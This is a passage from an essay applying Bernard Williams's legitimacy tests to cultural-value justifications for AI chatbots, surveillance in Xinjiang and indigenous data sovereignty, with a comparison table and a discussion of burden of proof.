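Independence is the hardest test to apply. It comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who wanted to know what distinguishes a legitimate state from successful domination. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) argues that a state claims authority over people and so owes each of them a justification beyond its power to coerce them. Sparta made no such claim over the Helots, the people it had enslaved. In an essay reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Williams recalls that Spartan officials at one period renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office.

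A state that claims authority can train people to accept its justification. Williams therefore proposed what he called the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification "does not count" if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

The principle does not make the belief false or let a critic dismiss everything that people learned at school. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes an earlier book in which Williams limits the point to people who discover that somebody's power is the sole reason they accept a moral claim. Williams imagined people who believe in the justice of their society because their instructors taught them to, and who trust the instructors because that society gave them authority. If these people look for an independent way to check their instructors and find none, they have no reason to go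 on believing.

Researchers can apply the principle to AI by checking how much of people's agreement remains after they hear the other side. In the social credit experiment, Chinese students who read about repression still supported the system on average, so their support evidently did not depend entirely on ignorance. Researchers can also compare people who grew up under a government with emigrants, or with older people who remember a different government, although emigrants may have left because they already disagreed.

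Williams himself saw that the main difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" coercive power. States shape nearly everyone's beliefs. An Estonian who believes in democracy probably learned about it at a school she had to attend. But she can also read attacks on democracy, argue with her teacher and vote for a party that wants a different syllabus. If she still believes in it, the school cannot be the only reason. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a critic who wants to dismiss a whole country's agreement has to show how the state blocked the alternatives.

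Aytac objects that the principle disqualifies people's acceptance even in some cases where nobody has dominated them. He cites social psychology research which found that people favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial, and that group loyalty distorts their beliefs. Suppose a state uses force against one group, and this leads members of another group to identify with the state. They then accept the state's justification only because they identify with it. The principle disqualifies their acceptance because the state's power produced it, even though the state has not coerced them. Aytac concludes that the principle needs revising to exclude only acceptance that rests on domination, including subtle forms of domination.

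He is right that the two things differ. A Han Chinese shopkeeper in Shanghai may support the policing of Uyghurs because it makes her feel the state is on her side, and it would be odd to call her its victim. But the objection matters less for judging a cultural appeal than for Williams's theory of the state. She agrees freely, but to the treatment of other people. Whether or not anyone has indoctrinated her, her agreement cannot replace that of a Uyghur shopkeeper in Kashgar.

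### Fit, timing and burden

The easiest way to judge whether a measure fits the value cited for it is to work out what the measure would look like if that value were the only reason for it, then compare that with the real measure. For example, some Chinese models often refused to help organize people in support of the government, and those refusals fit the value of harmony badly. Useful evidence includes technical specifications, search logs and refusals sorted by topic. But a bad fit can also result from incompetence. An engineer who is nervous about a vague law and working to a deadline may block far more than any official wanted.

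The timing of a cultural defence can show what prompted it. If a ministry first mentions communal values a week after a newspaper exposes its cameras, those values were probably not why it bought the cameras. Contracts, minutes and early drafts show when a reason first appeared. But people often have no cause to write a value down until somebody threatens it. The CARE principles came after the movement for open data, but that does not suggest indigenous peoples had only just started to care about their knowledge.

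The fact that a government benefits from its argument is the most tempting of these clues, but usually the weakest. Sidney Jones of Human Rights Watch traced both relativist and "growth first" arguments to the motives of authoritarian governments, according to a summary in the Carnegie Council's *Refocusing the Human Rights Debate in East Asia* (1995). Those governments did benefit from the arguments, but most people who defend a policy also benefit from the arguments they make for it.

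A gain to the claimant is weak evidence of pretext if sincere measures often bring one too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator begins by thinking pretext and sincerity equally likely. If nine in ten pretextual measures bring the claimant some gain, but eight in ten sincere ones do too, finding a gain raises the probability of pretext only from 50 to 53 per cent. Evidence that a system's use doesn't fit its stated purpose can be much stronger, because an honest claimant would produce it less often. If officials use six in ten pretextual systems mainly for something other than the stated purpose, but only one in ten sincere ones, finding such misuse raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent.

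The test of burden rests on the principle that people can give up their own privacy for a value but cannot give up someone else's. Applying it requires finding out who loses by the measure and what they think of it, through surveys of that group, complaints, or the number who leave when they are allowed to. Their opposition alone does not rule the measure out. Cameras in a market mostly burden pickpockets, for example, and safety rules burden companies. It therefore matters whether people carry a burden because of something they have done or because of their religion, language or ancestry.

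### Four cases

In the table below, the Estonian and indigenous cases concern claims about language, education and collective control. The Emirati case concerns the government version of ChatGPT discussed in early 2026, which OpenAI and G42 may never have built. China's government defends its policing in Xinjiang as protection from terrorism, so the tests in that case apply to the claim that public safety comes before privacy.

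| Test | Estonian student chatbot | Emirati government chatbot | Xinjiang policing | Indigenous data sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Passes: the state pays half the programme's costs and bargained for limits on student data | Passes on Arabic, after years of state investment; **evidence missing** on politics | Mixed: heavy spending on security, but mass detention made Uyghurs less safe | Varies: some peoples have refused outside companies; **evidence missing** for most |
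| Voice | Passes: press, courts and opposition are free | Fails: critics risk prison | Fails: Uyghurs cannot safely object | Varies with each people's own institutions |
| Independence | Mostly passes: schools teach the values, but people hear others | Doubtful: the state punishes the dissent that would test agreement | Fails for Uyghurs; unclear for Han Chinese | Mostly passes: peoples often make the claim against a state |
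| Fit | Passes on language and curriculum; **evidence missing** on political answers | Passes on dialect; **evidence missing** on the political line | Fails: the police app flagged lawful, everyday behaviour | Passes: a veto gives the people actual control |
| Timing and benefit | Mostly passes: students already used chatbots, though OpenAI gains users | Suspicious: talks overlapped with fundraising, but no proof of an exchange | Mixed: real attacks came first, but the state also gained political control | Passes: others were taking the data, and the people gain |
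| Burden | **Evidence missing** on Russian-speaking students | **Evidence missing** on civil servants and foreign residents | Fails: Uyghurs bear the cost and no free survey records their views | Mixed: members who want to share their own data may lose |

Adding up passes and failures is a poor way to judge a claim. A single law that punishes dissent can make the claim fail on voice, cast doubt on independence and hide the evidence about burden, so three bad results may have one cause. Five passes also do not make up for a serious violation under the sixth test.

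In Estonia, the timing is fairly easy to explain. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reports that officials knew students were already using chatbots for homework, thought a ban impractical and decided to redesign teaching. OpenAI gains a generation of users, and the state and private sources each pay for half of the programme, according to GovInsider. Neither fact suggests that Estonia's interest in its own language and curriculum is insincere.

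The burden cell is the hardest to fill in for Estonia. A free majority can sincerely want schools to teach in Estonian even though the change mainly burdens children who speak Russian at home. These students can complain safely, but most of them are too young to vote in national elections, and their parents are in a minority. The foundation that runs the programme could survey them in Russian and publish their answers separately. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that more than 20,000 students use the app, so even a modest random sample would include plenty of Russian speakers. The company also plans further localization, so this is a good time to run the survey.

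The Emirati chatbot is hardest to judge on fit, because nobody outside the project has published its political instructions. The government can reasonably argue that a chatbot that spoke respectfully of Sheikh Zayed, the country's first president, would fit Emirati culture. Many Emiratis sincerely revere him, and they grew up with loyalty to ruling families as part of their way of life. But according to the person who spoke to Albergotti, the UAE hoped for a political line consistent with the monarchy's, which can change much faster than the country's culture.

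The UAE's dispute with Qatar shows how to tell real pluralism from pretext. In June 2017 the UAE cut relations with Qatar, and its attorney general warned that expressing sympathy for Qatar could lead to years in prison. The two countries reconciled in January 2021. A chatbot that followed the monarchy's line would have condemned Qatar in 2018 and praised it in 2022, although Emirati culture had hardly changed. Researchers could therefore ask a chatbot the same political questions over several years and see whether its answers shift with official policy.

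The timing of the Emirati project raises suspicion but proves little. The Al-Monitor article *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) describes the November agreements as deepening OpenAI's ties to the country while the company sought money from Middle Eastern investors. But OpenAI also localized ChatGPT for Estonia, which has no comparable investment fund, so it evidently has reasons other than Gulf money to adapt its product. If outsiders found a hidden political line in the Emirati version and none in the Estonian one, the money would more plausibly explain the difference.

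For Xinjiang, the defence clearly fails on fit and burden but is harder to judge on timing and benefit. The deadly attacks of 2014 came before the worst of the surveillance. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported on leaked speeches from 2014 in which Xi Jinping privately told officials to wage a "struggle against terrorism, infiltration and separatism". China's leaders therefore cited terrorism in private as well as in public, so the public defence was probably not an invention. It was incomplete, though, because infiltration and separatism are broader and more political aims.

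Critics who rest their case on officials' bad faith could lose the argument. Even if every official in Xinjiang sincerely feared another bombing, the system still treated people as suspects because they avoided their front door. It may be a rights violation that some of those responsible sincerely defend, as Nyerere defended his villages.

Indigenous data sovereignty does well on most of the tests. Some peoples have also made sacrifices for it. For example, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, refused to give its recordings of the Māori language to foreign technology companies and built its own speech recognition instead. The difficult test is burden, because a people's institutions can refuse something that one of its members wants.

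Suppose a woman wants to give recordings of her grandmother singing to a company whose app could help her children learn the language, but her people's council refuses. The council has a good reason if the songs belong to several families, since she would also be giving away what is theirs. Its reason would be much weaker if it forbade her to record her own voice in ordinary conversation, because the right to take part in a culture includes some freedom to decide how to do so. A people could deal with most such disputes by publishing its rules and letting members appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. We would need to know how often members object, and what happens to them, before reaching a conclusion about any particular people.

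### Whether the tests favour liberal societies

A government could object that the tests are circular. It could argue that voice requires free speech, which is a liberal value, so Estonia would pass and the UAE would fail regardless of how their chatbots behave.

Williams offers a reply that does not depend on liberalism. He thought freedom of speech was a basic right because no one, citizen or otherwise, can find out what is actually going on without true information and the chance to criticise. This holds on any reasonable view of people's interests. A devout Muslim who wants her government to follow Islamic law also needs to know whether officials are using religion to hide theft.

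Williams was not a neutral judge, since he also believed that under modern conditions only some form of liberalism could justify a state's power. But he allowed that some non-liberal states had been legitimate in the past, and that some perhaps still were. Other values behind the tests are also widely shared. Columbia University's *Preamble section 7* lists protection from arbitrary rule, social order and a guaranteed place in the community among the moral aspirations of nearly all cultures, at least in general terms. Such agreement does not prove that a rule is right, a point made in the same text, but it does make the rule harder to call foreign.

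The objection is still partly right, because open societies produce more evidence in their own favour. It is therefore fair to let governments of closed societies use other evidence, such as old court rulings, customs that people keep without official pressure, and anonymous surveys. If a closed society's older laws reflect the same value that its exiles and villagers describe, it has a decent case even without a free press.

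Liberal societies can also fail these tests. When France banned the full veil in the name of "living together", the burden fell almost entirely on Muslim women who wore one, while the majority whose value the law expressed gave up nothing. France therefore does badly on burden, though it easily passes on voice because critics of the ban could publish and go to court.

### Mixed motives and selective judges

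People within a ministry or company may support the same measure for different reasons. One official might want to protect children, another might want a promotion, and the interior minister might want to win an election. It may therefore make no sense to look for a single actual reason behind it.

A measure that began sincerely can become a pretext. The European Court of Human Rights considered this in 2017 in the case of Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia. Prosecutors had proper grounds to arrest him for suspected crimes. Months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night, and the chief prosecutor pressed him for information about a former president's bank accounts and another politician's death. The judges asked what the main purpose of his detention had become, and decided that by then it was to get this information. Investigators can ask the same question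 about an AI system, since police may install cameras mainly to catch thieves and end up using them mainly to follow journalists.

It also helps to ask what the claimant would have done without the other benefit. A court might, for example, forbid a ministry to use its face recognition system at protests. If the ministry keeps the contract, fighting crime was probably reason enough to have it. If it cancels the next month, it probably wanted the system mainly for use at protests. Outsiders rarely get such a clear test, and sometimes they will have to say they do not know.

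Powerful governments may also apply the tests only to their rivals. Donnelly recalls that in 1994 a court in Singapore sentenced Michael Fay, an American teenager, to caning for vandalism. President Clinton protested with apparently genuine indignation while American states were executing people in the electric chair. Donnelly thinks such conduct makes relativism look far more attractive than it is. In the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen likewise finds little use in either the quick appeal to "Asian values" or Western anxiety about "Asian" ways.

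A government that applies its standards selectively can still be right about the governments it accuses. If the United States condemned Emirati censorship and ignored the same censorship by a closer ally, Emirati users would have lost just as much information. But selective testing gives everyone else a reason to suspect that the tests are a pretext for trade policy or military rivalry. Governments could reduce this suspicion by publishing their criteria before choosing their targets and by including themselves and an ally in every round. For example, the Global Partnership on AI could not fairly question the values of WAICO's members without also questioning those of Saudi Arabia, which recently joined the partnership.

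### Who should judge, and who should prove what

The best judges of whether an appeal to cultural difference is a pretext are people who have access to the evidence and little to gain from the answer. Independent courts come closest where they exist. Independent researchers could judge claims about chatbots if they are free to publish. UN experts can examine a policing system if the government lets them in. A rival government may supply useful evidence but should not be the only judge. People affected by a measure should always be able to give evidence anonymously. An indigenous people's own institutions should have the first say on claims about that people's data.

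The burden of proof should depend on what each party is trying to establish. Human rights law requires a government to justify restricting people's rights, so critics do not have to prove that the country's culture is the same as everyone else's.

Critics who allege pretext are also claiming that an official has misled people about the reason for a measure. They should have to prove this, because the charge is serious and often mistaken. Williams urged similar care with the even graver charge that a practice violates fundamental human rights, especially where people can decently suppose that the practice is legitimate. Critics who cannot prove pretext may still win if the government fails to justify its measure on the merits.

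Sometimes one side controls all the evidence. OpenAI and its customer would know what instructions a government chatbot follows, while a user in Abu Dhabi could only guess. If the company and its customer refuse to show the instructions even to an assessor bound to secrecy, the assessor can reasonably give less weight to their assurances. A government that jails people for conducting surveys cannot cite the lack of contrary surveys in its defence. The judges in Glukhin's case reasoned similarly when the Moscow police had kept no record of using face recognition.

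The burden of proof also shifts to the other party when the claimant wants only to be left alone. If an American company wants a people's recordings to train a commercial model, the company should explain why it needs them and what it will do with them, because it is the one making the request. The people should be able to refuse without proving that their culture is ancient, unanimous or different from everyone else's.
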